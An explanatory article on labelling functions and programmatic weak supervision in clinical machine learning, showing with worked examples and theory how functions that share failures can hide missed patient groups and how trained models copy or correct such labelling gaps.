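# Labelling functions in clinical machine learning and the patient groups they miss

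## How labelling functions label a medical dataset

A labelling function is a short computer program that takes one medical case as input, such as a radiology report or a hospital record, and either votes for a label or abstains. Researchers write a handful of these programs, run them over thousands of unlabelled cases, combine the votes into one label per case and train a model on the result. This approach, called programmatic weak supervision, spares doctors most of the labelling by hand. However, the functions can all fail on the same recognisable group of patients, such as those scanned on one make of machine, and a model trained on their labels may then fail on that group too.

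*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its mathematical form by setting out a way to combine many fallible rules. An older technique, distant supervision, labelled text by matching it against a single database and took every match as correct. Data programming instead let users write functions that overlap and contradict one another, and it estimated how often each one errs. Snorkel, the software that put the idea into practice, followed in 2017, and Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) describe it in full in *Snorkel*. In June 2026, Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, was still using the software to combine labels for hospital discharge summaries.

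### Why experts write rules instead of labels

A diagnostic model learns from labelled cases, often tens of thousands of them, and only trained clinicians can label them. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, assumed a median reading time of 1 minute 38 seconds for a chest X-ray and 6 minutes 38 seconds for a CT scan of the head. At that pace, one radiologist would need about 1,360 hours to read their 50,000 chest X-rays, with no second reader to catch mistakes. Privacy rules also make it hard for hospitals to share labelled notes, and a hand-labelled dataset is expensive to change when someone revises the definition of the disease, as Fries, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ontology-driven weak supervision for clinical entity classification in electronic health records*. Hospitals can share a labelling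 rule without sharing any patient's data, and changing the rule takes minutes.

In the study by Dunnmon and colleagues, a radiology fellow wrote 20 labelling functions for the same 50,000 X-rays in under eight hours, checking them against 200 labelled reports. The functions averaged six lines of code across the study's four tasks.

Most labelling functions search text. One, LF_pneumo, votes "abnormal" if a report contains a word that begins with "pneumo". Others use cruder cues, such as the length of the report, since short reports tend to describe normal scans. Negation and doubt are harder to handle. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labelled 224,316 chest radiographs with a program that searches each report's summary for phrases on a list compiled by radiologists. The program classes each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, then merges the mentions into one label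 for each of 14 findings. It checks for "cannot exclude" before "exclude", because a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would mark the lung as normal in a report that says "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which expresses doubt about a collapsed lung. CheXpert in effect uses one large labelling function per finding, with no other functions that could outvote it.

Some labelling functions use structured records. Murin wrote 15 that each vote positive if a relevant diagnosis code appears in the admission record and otherwise abstain. Fries and colleagues built functions that look up the words of a clinical note in medical ontologies, which are organised vocabularies of diseases, drugs and body parts. These functions take the longest match, so "lung cancer" counts as a disease and the "lung" inside it does not count separately as anatomy. Where a scan has no usable report, an expert can set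 thresholds on measurements computed from the image, as in a project on malformed aortic valves.

Since about 2022, a labelling function can also be a question put to a language model. *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) attaches a "label map" to each question to turn answers into votes. Its running example is a spam filter that asks whether a comment tells the reader to do something. "Yes" counts as a vote for spam, but "no" counts as an abstention because plenty of spam makes no such request. Similarly, the mention of a chest drain in a hospital report suggests a collapsed lung, but its absence is little evidence either way. Murin extended this approach by deriving 96 functions from three wordings of one long prompt.

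Current language models can also read and label reports themselves. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities. The model's labels matched the dataset's existing labels 96.4% of the time, and radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of the 97 general disagreements they reviewed. In other recent work, a language model writes the rules and ordinary code runs them. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system on eleven general text datasets.

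### One chest X-ray report, from votes to trained model

A sample report in the CheXpert paper describes an unremarkable outline of the heart and central chest, a diffuse net-like pattern in the lungs that could come from infection or old scarring, no fluid around the lungs, no pneumothorax, and some old rib fractures. Suppose three functions are applied to this report to label the X-ray as normal or abnormal. A fracture rule votes "abnormal" if the text mentions a fracture without denying it. LF_pneumo votes as described above. A third rule votes "normal" if the text contains the word "unremarkable". Suppose also that their votes are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. These accuracies are invented.

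The fracture rule correctly votes "abnormal". LF_pneumo also votes "abnormal", but only because it matched the word "pneumothorax" in a sentence saying there was none. The third rule votes "normal" because the heart's outline is unremarkable, even though the lungs are abnormal.

Repeating this for every report produces the label matrix, with one row per report and one column per function. The table shows the sample report and three invented ones, with the probability calculated by combining the entries in each row.

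| Report | Fracture rule (0.9) | LF_pneumo (0.8) | "Unremarkable" rule (0.6) | Probability of "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CheXpert sample | abnormal | abnormal | normal | 0.96 |
| "Unremarkable study" | abstain | abstain | normal | 0.40 |
| "Clear lungs, no pneumothorax" | abstain | abnormal | abstain | 0.80 |
| "Hazy shadowing at the left base" | abstain | abstain | abstain | 0.50 |

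Real label matrices are mostly empty. In the chest X-ray task that Ratner and colleagues used to test Snorkel, an average of 2.3 of the 18 functions voted on each report.

The label model, the statistical model that combines the votes, produces the last column. Its simplest version, from the 2016 paper, assumes that each function votes with some probability β and, when it votes, is right with probability α. It also assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the functions err independently of one another. A function votes "abnormal" with probability βα if the case is abnormal and β(1 − α) if it is normal. β cancels in the ratio of these probabilities, so the vote multiplies the odds of "abnormal" by α/(1 − α). A vote for "normal" divides the odds by the same factor. An abstention has probability 1 − β in either class, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

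For the sample report, the three factors are 0.9/0.1 = 9, 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The first two rules vote "abnormal" and the third votes "normal", so the odds of "abnormal" are 9 × 4 / 1.5 = 24 to 1, a probability of 24/25, or 0.96. A simple majority vote would also have chosen "abnormal". If the fracture rule had voted "abnormal" and the other two "normal", the odds of "abnormal" would have been 9 / (4 × 1.5) = 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6, but a majority vote would have chosen "normal".

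Both assumptions can fail. In the chest X-ray data of Dunnmon and colleagues, 80% of cases were abnormal, so the prior odds are 4 to 1, and including them in the product raises the sample report's probability to about 0.99. The independence assumption is more doubtful. Three wordings of one prompt, given to the same language model, will probably produce many of the same mistakes, and a label model that treats them as independent will give probabilities that are too extreme. In practice, the label model must also estimate the functions' accuracies from how often they agree and disagree, without gold labels (labels made by experts and treated as the truth).

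The probabilistic labels then train the end model, the classifier that will meet new patients. Ordinary training penalises the model for its distance from a single right answer. A noise-aware loss averages the penalty over both possible answers, weighted by the label model's probabilities. For the sample report it is

0.96 × loss(prediction, abnormal) + 0.04 × loss(prediction, normal).

With a label of 0.96, the usual logarithmic loss for a predicted probability p is −0.96 log p − 0.04 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.96. Training therefore pushes the end model to match the confidence of its labels, even when they are wrong. The 0.80 in the table's third row is a mistake, so training on that case pushes the model towards classifying a clear chest as abnormal.

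### Labelling an image through its report

In this example the functions process text, but the end model takes only the X-ray as input. Dunnmon and colleagues call this arrangement cross-modal. The report supplies labels during training but isn't used afterwards, because when the scanner produces a new image, nobody has yet written the report.

Averaged over four tasks, the models scored within 1.75 points of models trained on the full hand-labelled datasets. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, given here as a percentage, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. All the data came from one hospital, and the average does not show how well the models worked for any particular group of patients.

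A label taken from a report is also a substitute for a label of the image. A knee examination in the same study could include several X-rays but had one report, so every image took the report's label, whether or not the abnormality was visible in it. The problem is subtler with chest X-rays. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists label 650 Cambridge X-rays without the reports, and the 650 reports without the X-rays. Agreement between the two sets of labels depended strongly on the disease, and switching from one set to the other changed which models performed best. One cause of disagreement is that whoever writes a report knows the patient's history and is answering a clinical question. Another is that a report may not mention a finding at all, so the radiologists could label a report "not mentioned"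 as well as positive, negative or uncertain, the three options they had for an image.

### Three ways to miss a group of patients

Coverage is the share of cases on which a labelling function, or a set of them, votes. A conflict occurs when two functions vote differently on the same case, as they did on the sample report. A slice is a group of cases that share a describable attribute, such as one scanner type or one form of a disease. A labelling gap is a slice on which the functions mostly abstain or mostly vote wrongly.

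A system with high overall coverage can still have a gap. Lam and colleagues' system reached 98.9% coverage on average. In a set of 50,000 X-rays, the remaining 1.1% would be 550 cases, which could be scattered at random or all come from the same kind of patient.

The effect on a missed group depends on how the pipeline treats cases on which every labelling function abstains. One option is to drop them. When Fries and colleagues trained their end model, they masked out every word on which all functions had abstained, so those words contributed nothing to the loss. Irvin and colleagues tried something similar with uncertain findings and gave the standard warning that leaving cases out can bias a model unless they are missing at random. Uncertain findings were also numerous in CheXpert. For consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, 12.78% of studies had an uncertain label and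 only 6.78% a positive one. Dropping cases at least avoids training the end model on false labels for them, and the model may still classify them correctly. In an example from Ratner and colleagues, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence linking magnesium to a muscle disease, but the end model classified it correctly. Dunnmon and colleagues avoided dropping cases on two of their tasks by training an intermediate text model on the label model's output and using it to label every report.

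The other option, often taken without much notice, is to count a case without votes as negative. CheXpert's program leaves a finding blank if the report does not mention it, yet for every finding the published counts of positive, uncertain and negative studies add up to the same total of 187,641, so the negatives include the blanks. For most patients this is harmless, since radiologists usually mention what they see. It would be less harmless for intensive care patients who have an X-ray every day, if their reports often contain little more than "no change". *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) also used CheXpert's patterns for detecting mentions, so a finding worded in a way those patterns don't cover will be treated as unmentioned in both datasets.

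Callahan, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records*, followed 2,704 patients with a single hip implant. Only 78 had a diagnosis or billing code for revision surgery, the operation that repairs or replaces the implant. A model trained on labels from labelling functions found 504 revisions in the clinical notes, 63 of which were also coded, so the notes and codes together gave 519. Some of the 504 will be false alarms, because about one in six of the model's detections of implant complications was wrong on test data. Even so, treating a missing code as "no revision" would have mislabelled most of the patients who had a revision.

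Language models have not removed this difficulty. Murin allowed three answers to each question about a discharge summary: yes, no and not documented. The median agreement between different wordings of the prompt was 0.69 for one model and 0.68 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement disappeared once Murin merged "no" with "not documented". Changing the wording mainly affected whether a model answered that the note had ruled out a finding (a negative vote) or had not mentioned it (an abstention), rather than whether the finding was present.

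Other cases receive wrong votes, as with LF_pneumo's reading of "no pneumothorax" and the mishandled "cannot exclude". On 1,000 test reports, the labeller behind an earlier public dataset scored 0.167 out of 1 at recognising uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, while CheXpert's scored 0.762. If one hospital's radiologists favour such phrases, the errors will be concentrated among that hospital's patients. Errors can also be concentrated in one disease. When Yamagishi had radiologists review 99 cases where GPT-5.4 and the existing labels disagreed about swollen lymph nodes, they sided with GPT-5.4 in 91.

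The three forms differ in how easily a developer can detect them. Dropped cases lower the coverage figure. Default negatives do not lower it once the pipeline has filled in the blanks, and their errors are always missed cases of disease. Wrong votes can either miss disease or indicate it where there is none, and if the functions agree, there is no conflict to alert the developer.

### Labelling gaps and other reasons a model fails on a slice

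A model can also do badly on a group for reasons unrelated to its labels. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sorts the groups on which models fail, called slices, into three types. A rare slice has too few training examples. In one set of pelvic X-rays, for example, models did poorly on a type of hip fracture that seldom appeared there. In a correlation slice, a shortcut that the model has learned no longer works. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can come to rely on the drain and miss patients who have not yet been treated. In a noisy-label slice, the training labels are wrong more often than in other cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues list imaging rules that only work on one type of scanner as a possible cause. They also place the aortic valve project in this category, based on the argument that its labelling functions may have missed whole slices rather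 than on a measured error rate.

Default negatives and wrong votes directly produce noisy-label slices. Dropped cases make a slice rare in the training set, even if it is common in the hospital. A labelling function can also create a shortcut. For example, one that labels collapsed lungs by looking for the word "drain" ties the disease to its treatment in the training labels.

Collecting more scans helps with a rare slice if the functions label its cases correctly. It doesn't help patients on whom every function abstains, because the functions will abstain on the new scans too. In a noisy-label slice, the same functions will mislabel new scans at the same rate.

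## Theory: why combining labelling functions can hide a group they all miss

The worked example took the accuracies of its three functions as given, but a real label model has to estimate them from how often the functions agree. This works if the functions make their mistakes independently. If they all fail on the same group of patients, the label model counts their shared failures as agreement and overestimates their accuracy.

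### Estimating accuracy from agreement

We code a vote for "abnormal" as +1 and a vote for "normal" as −1, and code the unknown true label Y the same way. A function's vote λ multiplied by Y is then +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product, a, is the function's correlation with the truth if the two classes are equally common and the function is equally accurate on both. A function that is right 90% of the time has a = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In general, the accuracy is (1 + a)/2.

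Nobody can observe a without gold labels, but anyone can observe the product of two functions' votes, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. Since Y² = 1, λ₁λ₂ equals (λ₁Y)(λ₂Y). If the two functions err independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[λ₁λ₂] = a₁a₂.

A third function adds E[λ₁λ₃] = a₁a₃ and E[λ₂λ₃] = a₂a₃. Multiplying the two equations that contain a₁ and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

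a₁ = √(E[λ₁λ₂] × E[λ₁λ₃] / E[λ₂λ₃]).

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used this formula to build a label model that fitted its parameters 170 times faster, on average, than earlier iterative methods. Suppose three functions vote on every report and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, so their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The pairs will agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of reports, so the average products of their votes are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Without anyone reading a report, the formula then gives √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8 for the first function, which corresponds to 90% accuracy.

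When one class is more common, the formula uses the covariance of the votes instead of their average product. *StackingNet* gives the general form, in which a factor of 1 − b² shrinks the covariance, where b is the difference between the two classes' shares. With 80% of cases abnormal, as in the chest X-ray data of Dunnmon and colleagues, b is 0.6 and the factor is 0.64. Functions that can only vote one way, such as Murin's 15 diagnosis-code rules, need a different model. Any two of them agree whenever both vote, so the formula would rate them all as perfect if applied to those cases.

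The square root also does not determine the sign of a. Functions that were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as the three above. Fu and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that the functions are better than chance on average.

With more than three functions, there are many possible trios, which give different estimates. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the label model scored 23.8 points lower on average with randomly chosen trios than with the mean or median over all trios. *Comprehensively identifying Long Covid articles with human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2022) describes a biomedical project that averaged in this way, after discarding pairs of functions whose agreement might be due to chance.

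### When every function misses the same patients

Suppose three functions are each 95% accurate on nine tenths of patients, with independent errors, and all three are wrong about everyone in the remaining tenth. For the first nine tenths, a is 0.9 and the average product of two votes is 0.81. In the last tenth the functions are all wrong, so they always agree and the product is 1. Over all patients the average is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.829. Every pair has the same average, so the formula reduces to √0.829 ≈ 0.91, which is an estimated accuracy of 95.5%. The true accuracy is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%.

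The estimate is slightly higher than the 95% that the formula would have given if the functions had worked equally well for everyone. It keeps rising as the missed group grows:

| Share of patients all three functions get wrong | Average product of two votes | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.810 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 0.829 | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 0.848 | 96.0% | 76.0% |
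| 30% | 0.867 | 96.6% | 66.5% |

The example is more extreme than most clinical cases would be. Rules may vote "normal" for every patient in a group because the group's reports describe the disease in words the rules don't cover, but those votes are still right for the healthy patients.

The inflated accuracy estimates then determine how much each vote counts. At an estimated accuracy of 95.5%, each vote multiplies the odds by about 21, so three matching votes give odds of more than 9,000 to 1 that the label is right. The three functions are in fact unanimously right about 77% of patients and unanimously wrong about 10%, so the true odds are less than 8 to 1. Every patient in the missed tenth gets a wrong label with an estimated probability close to 1 of being right.

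Measuring the accuracies with gold labels would not fully solve the problem, because even at the true figure of 85.5%, three matching votes give odds of about 205 to 1. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) splits a label model's error into parts. One part comes from misjudging the accuracies, and enough gold labels remove it. Another comes from multiplying the votes together as if they were independent, and it remains even when the accuracies are exactly right. More unlabelled data removes neither part. On a film-review task, the paper's label model had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 64.81 out of 100 when fitted to unlabelled reviews, and 71.79 when fitted to the same number of labelled ones.

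A better formula could not correct the estimate if it used only the same votes. At a second hospital, the functions could produce an identical label matrix, row for row, but be right in all their votes on the last tenth. Their true accuracy there would be 0.9 × 95% + 10% = 95.5%, the figure the formula gives for the first hospital. The hospitals differ only in their true labels, which the label model has no access to.

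Shared abstentions do less harm to the estimates. If the three functions all abstained on the last tenth, those patients would drop out of the calculation and the estimate would be 95%, which is correct for the patients who did get votes. Coverage would fall to 90%, so a developer would at least have a reason to investigate.

There is now some evidence that language models used as labellers tend to fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known answer. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the three provided about as much information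 as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between errors in the invented example above is 0.66, which is not far from the average for these models.

Errors correlated about as strongly across models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. Part of the high correlation may be an artefact, since three accurate judges will all be marked wrong wherever the reference answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the reference answers barely changed the correlation, but they report this for five weaker models, each used with two styles of prompt, and those models' own mistakes would hide the effect. The task was also not medical, but the results still give little support to treating several language-model labellers as independent.

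### One accuracy for every patient

The simple label model has a second fault, which can arise even when only some of the functions fail. It gives each function a single accuracy for the whole dataset. *Socratic Learning* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that a function's accuracy is rarely the same throughout, because people write rules with only some of the cases in mind.

A labelling function that is 95% accurate on nine tenths of patients and 55% accurate on the rest has an average accuracy of 91%, so its vote multiplies the odds by about 10 for everyone. If a second function is 80% accurate on all patients, its vote multiplies the odds by 4. When the two disagree about a patient in the last tenth, the label model gives odds of 2.5 to 1 in favour of the first function's label. The odds should be more than 3 to 1 in favour of the second's, because the first function is barely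 better than chance for these patients.

Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, turned this idea into a model in which each function has a best point, a kind of case on which it is most accurate, and gets worse with distance from it. If θ is the function's strength at its best point and d is the distance of a case from that point, the strength for that case is θ/(1 + d), and the accuracy works out as

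1 / (1 + exp(−2θ/(1 + d))).

A function that is 95% accurate at its best point is 81% accurate at distance 1 from that point, 68% at distance 3 and 57% at distance 9. The unit of distance depends on how one measures the features.

The model then adds a second group of people with the same underlying characteristics as the first, and the same relation between those characteristics and the true label, but with shifted recorded features. Shin and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses credit scores. Immigrants have had less time to build up a credit history, so a score threshold that works for other applicants may misjudge them. Their theorem shows that as the shift moves the second group further from the point where a labelling function is most accurate, the function's accuracy on that group tends to one half, which is random guessing, while its accuracy on the first group stays the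 same. The labelling function alone can therefore create unfairness, even when the true labels are perfectly fair.

They checked the model on Adult, a dataset of US census records, with labelling functions they wrote for the purpose. Accuracy fell with distance from the best point, and one function's accuracy was between 0.9 and 1.0 in one group but between 0.6 and 0.7 in the other. The fall with distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because they located each best point by measuring accuracy around it, so accuracy would tend to be lower elsewhere anyway. The difference between the groups, which is the result that matters here, does not have this problem.

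In this model a function never does worse than chance, so even the limiting case, where the functions guess at random, is milder than the example of the missed tenth. Two functions that guess independently disagree half the time, so the group shows up as a cluster of conflicts. If the three functions had guessed at random on the last tenth, the agreement formula would have given an accuracy of 92.7% against a true 90.5%, an error of about two points instead of ten. But medical rules can do worse than chance. Any other rule that matched the word "pneumothorax" without checking for negation would share LF_pneumo's mistake.

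The labelling functions may also all be most accurate for similar patients, so they all get worse for the same patients. Statisticians who evaluate diagnostic tests without a gold standard have long faced this problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the sensitivity of every test may depend on how severe the disease is. Tests that work in quite different ways can therefore still miss the same mild cases.

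### Modelling the dependencies between functions

One reply is to model how the functions depend on one another instead of assuming they are independent. Ratner and colleagues (2016) already let users supply a graph of dependencies, such as a "fixing" dependency, where one function votes mainly to correct another's mistakes. Later methods learn the graph from the votes. In *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019) split the inverse of the votes' covariance matrix into two parts. One part is sparse, with a few large entries for pairs of functions that depend directly on each other. The other is spread across all the functions, and they attribute it to the true label. This raised F1 by up to 4.64 points on their tasks compared with assuming independence.

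The split requires many functions, and most pairs of them must be independent. Even in the easiest case, where each function depends on at most one other and all are equally accurate, a unique answer is guaranteed only with at least 41 functions, whereas the radiology fellow working with Dunnmon and colleagues wrote 20 for chest X-rays.

A small number of labelling functions gives too little information to estimate how their errors depend on each other. Three tests that each return positive or negative can produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. A model with independent errors already uses all seven to estimate the prevalence of the disease and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, had this problem in veterinary medicine, where adding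 terms for dependence left too little information for a unique estimate.

Modelling dependencies can also make the end model worse. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, used true labels to find the strongest dependencies among 135 word-based functions for film reviews and 85 for short biographies. Modelling more than a handful of these dependencies lowered the end model's area under the ROC curve by up to 8 points compared with ignoring them all. This does not contradict the result of Varma and colleagues, who modelled simpler, pairwise dependencies. Rühling Cachay and colleagues advise keeping a small labelled set for comparing label models, which means no longer relying on votes alone.

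Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a less demanding correction, which estimates each function's accuracy from every available trio and takes the median, so that trios containing a dependent pair become outliers. This raised the F1 score on the film reviews from 64.81 to 68.12, though fitting the model to just 120 labelled reviews did slightly better, at 68.92. The guarantee holds only if the number of functions, m, is greater than five and fewer than (m − 1)(m − 2)/4 pairs are dependent. For 18 functions, that means fewer than 68 of the 153 pairs. If all 18 get a slice wrong, all 153 pairs become dependent, so every trio gives a wrong estimate and the median is wrong as well.

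More elaborate methods fail for the same reason. They look for dependence confined to some of the functions, and treat whatever all the functions share as the truth. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this, because its model for language-model judges allows for several hidden causes of agreement, such as a shared preference for long answers. The method still has to identify which cause is the truth, and by default it picks the strongest, on the reasoning that the others are weaker or affect only some judges. In the example of the missed tenth, the strongest cause matches the truth for nine tenths of patients and is the opposite of the truth for the rest. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where the default may fail, but the votes alone give no way to tell that this is such a case.

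### Estimating accuracy region by region

The other reply is to give each function a different accuracy for different kinds of patient. In *Shoring Up the Foundations*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) represent each case as a point in the embedding space of a large pretrained model, where similar cases should lie close together. They divide the space into regions and apply the agreement formula within each one. This works only if the true label and the functions' behaviour change little within a region, the functions err independently there, and someone supplies the share of positive cases in each region. Smaller regions let the accuracies match the patients more closely but leave fewer votes for estimating each accuracy.

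This works well for the function that was 95% accurate for most patients and 55% for the rest, as long as enough other functions still work in the region where it is weak, because their disagreements with it lower its estimated accuracy there. But if a region coincides with a slice that all the functions get wrong, they agree on every case in it. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 100%, compared with 95.5% over all patients, and the label model becomes even more confident in the wrong labels. Even one good function may not prevent this. Suppose two functions are always wrong in a region and a third is always right. Under Fu and colleagues' assumption that functions beat chance on average, the formula rates the two wrong ones as perfect in that region and the third as always wrong, so the label model reverses the only correct votes. Shin and colleagues' correction, which maps the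 worse-labelled group onto the better-labelled one, can fail in the same way because it uses the agreement formula to decide which group is labelled worse.

Knowing the share of positive cases in each region could expose some gaps. If a developer knows that 30% of patients in a region have the disease and the functions vote "normal" for all of them, the functions are clearly missing those patients. But the developer has to learn that share from something other than the votes. Varma and colleagues' Socratic learning also uses outside information. It looks for features of the cases on which the label model and the end model disagree, and it depends on the end model not having learned the same errors.

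Gold labels are the most direct source, but they have to include the missed patients. A random sample of 120 cases would contain about 12 from a group that makes up 10% of patients, but only about one from a group that makes up 1%.

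## Theory: when a trained model copies a labelling gap and when it corrects it

Suppose that 1,000 patients in a training set have a disease, 900 in its typical form and 100 in an atypical form. The labelling functions vote "positive" for 90% of the typical patients and 10% of the atypical ones, and the pipeline marks the rest negative. As a result, 820 diseased patients (810 typical and 10 atypical) have a positive label and 180 have a negative one. Suppose also that all the healthy patients have correct negative labels and that the end model can distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones. What it learns about the atypical patients depends on whether it can also distinguish the two forms.

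If the model can't tell the typical and atypical forms apart, it gives all 1,000 patients the same score. Since 82% of their labels are positive, training pushes that score towards 0.82, and at the usual threshold of 0.5 the model flags everyone, including the 180 patients with wrong labels. If it can tell the forms apart, it learns a score of about 0.9 for typical patients and 0.1 for atypical ones, so it flags almost none of the atypical group, whereas the labelling functions found ten of them.

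The outcome changes if the pipeline drops the 180 unmatched patients instead of labelling them negative. The 820 who remain all have positive labels, so a model that can't distinguish the two forms still flags everyone. A model that can distinguish them has ten correctly labelled atypical cases to learn from, but ten may be too few, especially if they are unusual for their group. A dataset ten times as large would supply 100 such cases, whereas with default negative labels the group's score would stay at 0.1 even in the larger dataset.

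Dropping patients works only if some functions vote "negative" for healthy people. With positive-only functions such as Murin's diagnosis-code rules, it would leave no negative cases to train on.

### Predictions as averages over groups

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, give the general form of this argument. They consider a training set in which one group's diseased patients have wrong negative labels more often than other patients do. For an image x, the chance of a positive label is an average over the groups g to which the patient might belong:

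P(positive label | x) = Σ P(positive label | x, g) × P(g | x).

A model trained on these labels approximates the left-hand side. In the example, the score is 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), where w is the probability, given the image, that a diseased patient has the typical form. Separability is how well a model can tell from the input alone that a case belongs to a given slice. With no separability, w equals the share of typical patients, 0.9, for everyone, so the score is 0.82. With perfect separability, w is 1 for typical patients and 0 for the others, so their scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

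Between these extremes, the score drops below 0.5 only when the atypical form is more likely than the typical one. The odds that a diseased patient is atypical start at 1 to 9, so the model misses a patient only if the image is more than nine times as likely under the atypical form as under the typical one. If only 1% of diseased patients were atypical, the factor would be 99. A faint visual sign of group membership therefore rarely causes a miss when the group is small, but a clear one, such as the mark of a particular scanner, can easily exceed either factor.

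Training on these labels also pushes the model to detect such signs. A model that gives every diseased patient a score of 0.82 has an average logarithmic loss of 0.47 on them. Giving the two forms separate scores of 0.9 and 0.1 reduces it to 0.33. With correct labels, telling the two forms apart would not reduce the loss. The images limit how well the model can separate the forms, and the labelling gap pushes it towards that limit. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports this effect for models that outline structures in images. As the researchers corrupted more of one group's labels, the groups moved further apart in the model's internal representation.

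Low separability doesn't always help the missed group. Suppose the disease is atypical in 600 patients and typical in 400. The functions now find 60 of the atypical patients and 360 of the typical ones, or 420 of the 1,000, so a model that can't tell the two forms apart learns a score of 0.42 for all of them and flags nobody. It misses even the typical patients, 90% of whom were labelled correctly. A model that could tell the forms apart would still flag the 400 typical patients.

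A comparison between groups would not detect the worse of these two models, because its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) is zero in both groups. In milder cases, both groups lose the same few points. Jones and colleagues conclude that fairness measures based on group differences may be unsuitable where separability is low, and that the size of the shared loss depends on the size of the group and the proportion of its labels that are wrong. Detecting the loss requires gold labels for the whole population or a comparison with a model trained on better labels. Jones and colleagues test the argument in experiments with planted errors, and *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tests it in mammography.

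High separability makes the gap easier to find, but only with gold labels. In the original example, the model that flags only typical patients agrees with 90% of the typical patients' training labels. It also agrees with 90% of the atypical patients' labels, because it classifies all of these patients as negative and the pipeline labelled 90% of them negative. If a developer tested the model on labels from the same functions, it would appear equally accurate for both groups.

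### Random errors and rule-shaped errors

A common reassurance about cheap labels is that models tolerate noise. This is true of random errors. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the classic result. If every label flips with the same probability ρ, whoever the patient is, then a model's expected rate of disagreement with the flipped labels is

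ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × (the model's true error).

As long as ρ is below one half, a model with a lower true error also disagrees less with the noisy labels. With enough data, training on the noisy labels therefore selects the same best model as training on correct labels would.

Labelling functions that fail on a slice can reverse this order. The table compares two models on the 1,000 diseased patients from the original example. In both sets of labels, 18% are wrong.

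| Model | True error | Disagreement with labels flipped at random | Disagreement with the functions' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all 1,000 patients | 0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Flags only the 900 typical patients | 10% | 24.4% | 10.0% |

The better model disagrees with the labels less often when the errors are random flips, but the worse model does so when the labels come from the labelling functions. The worse model then contradicts only the labels of the 90 typical patients who were labelled wrongly and the ten atypical patients who were labelled correctly. Selecting a model by its fit to held-out labels from the same functions would therefore favour the one that misses the atypical group.

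The same holds for a single patient's score. Random flips change a true probability p into p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ, which is closer to 0.5 than p but on the same side of it. With 30% of labels flipped, 0.9 becomes 0.66 and 0.6 becomes 0.54, so a decision made at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't change.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out exactly when flipped labels leave the decision unchanged. The flip rate can vary between patients, as long as each patient's rate is below one half and the same in both directions. If the input fully determines the true label, the rates in the two directions can differ, and the correct label only has to be the most common one among patients with the same features. The input does determine the true label in the opening example, where the typical patients meet this condition but the atypical ones, 90% of whose labels are wrong, do not.

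Zhu and colleagues define the zero-signal region as the part of the population where the best decision under the noisy labels differs from the truly best decision. They prove that in a two-class problem, if patients with too little signal make up a share ε of the population, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2. The same noisy labels can be consistent with opposite true labels in that region, as with the two hospitals that produced identical label matrices.

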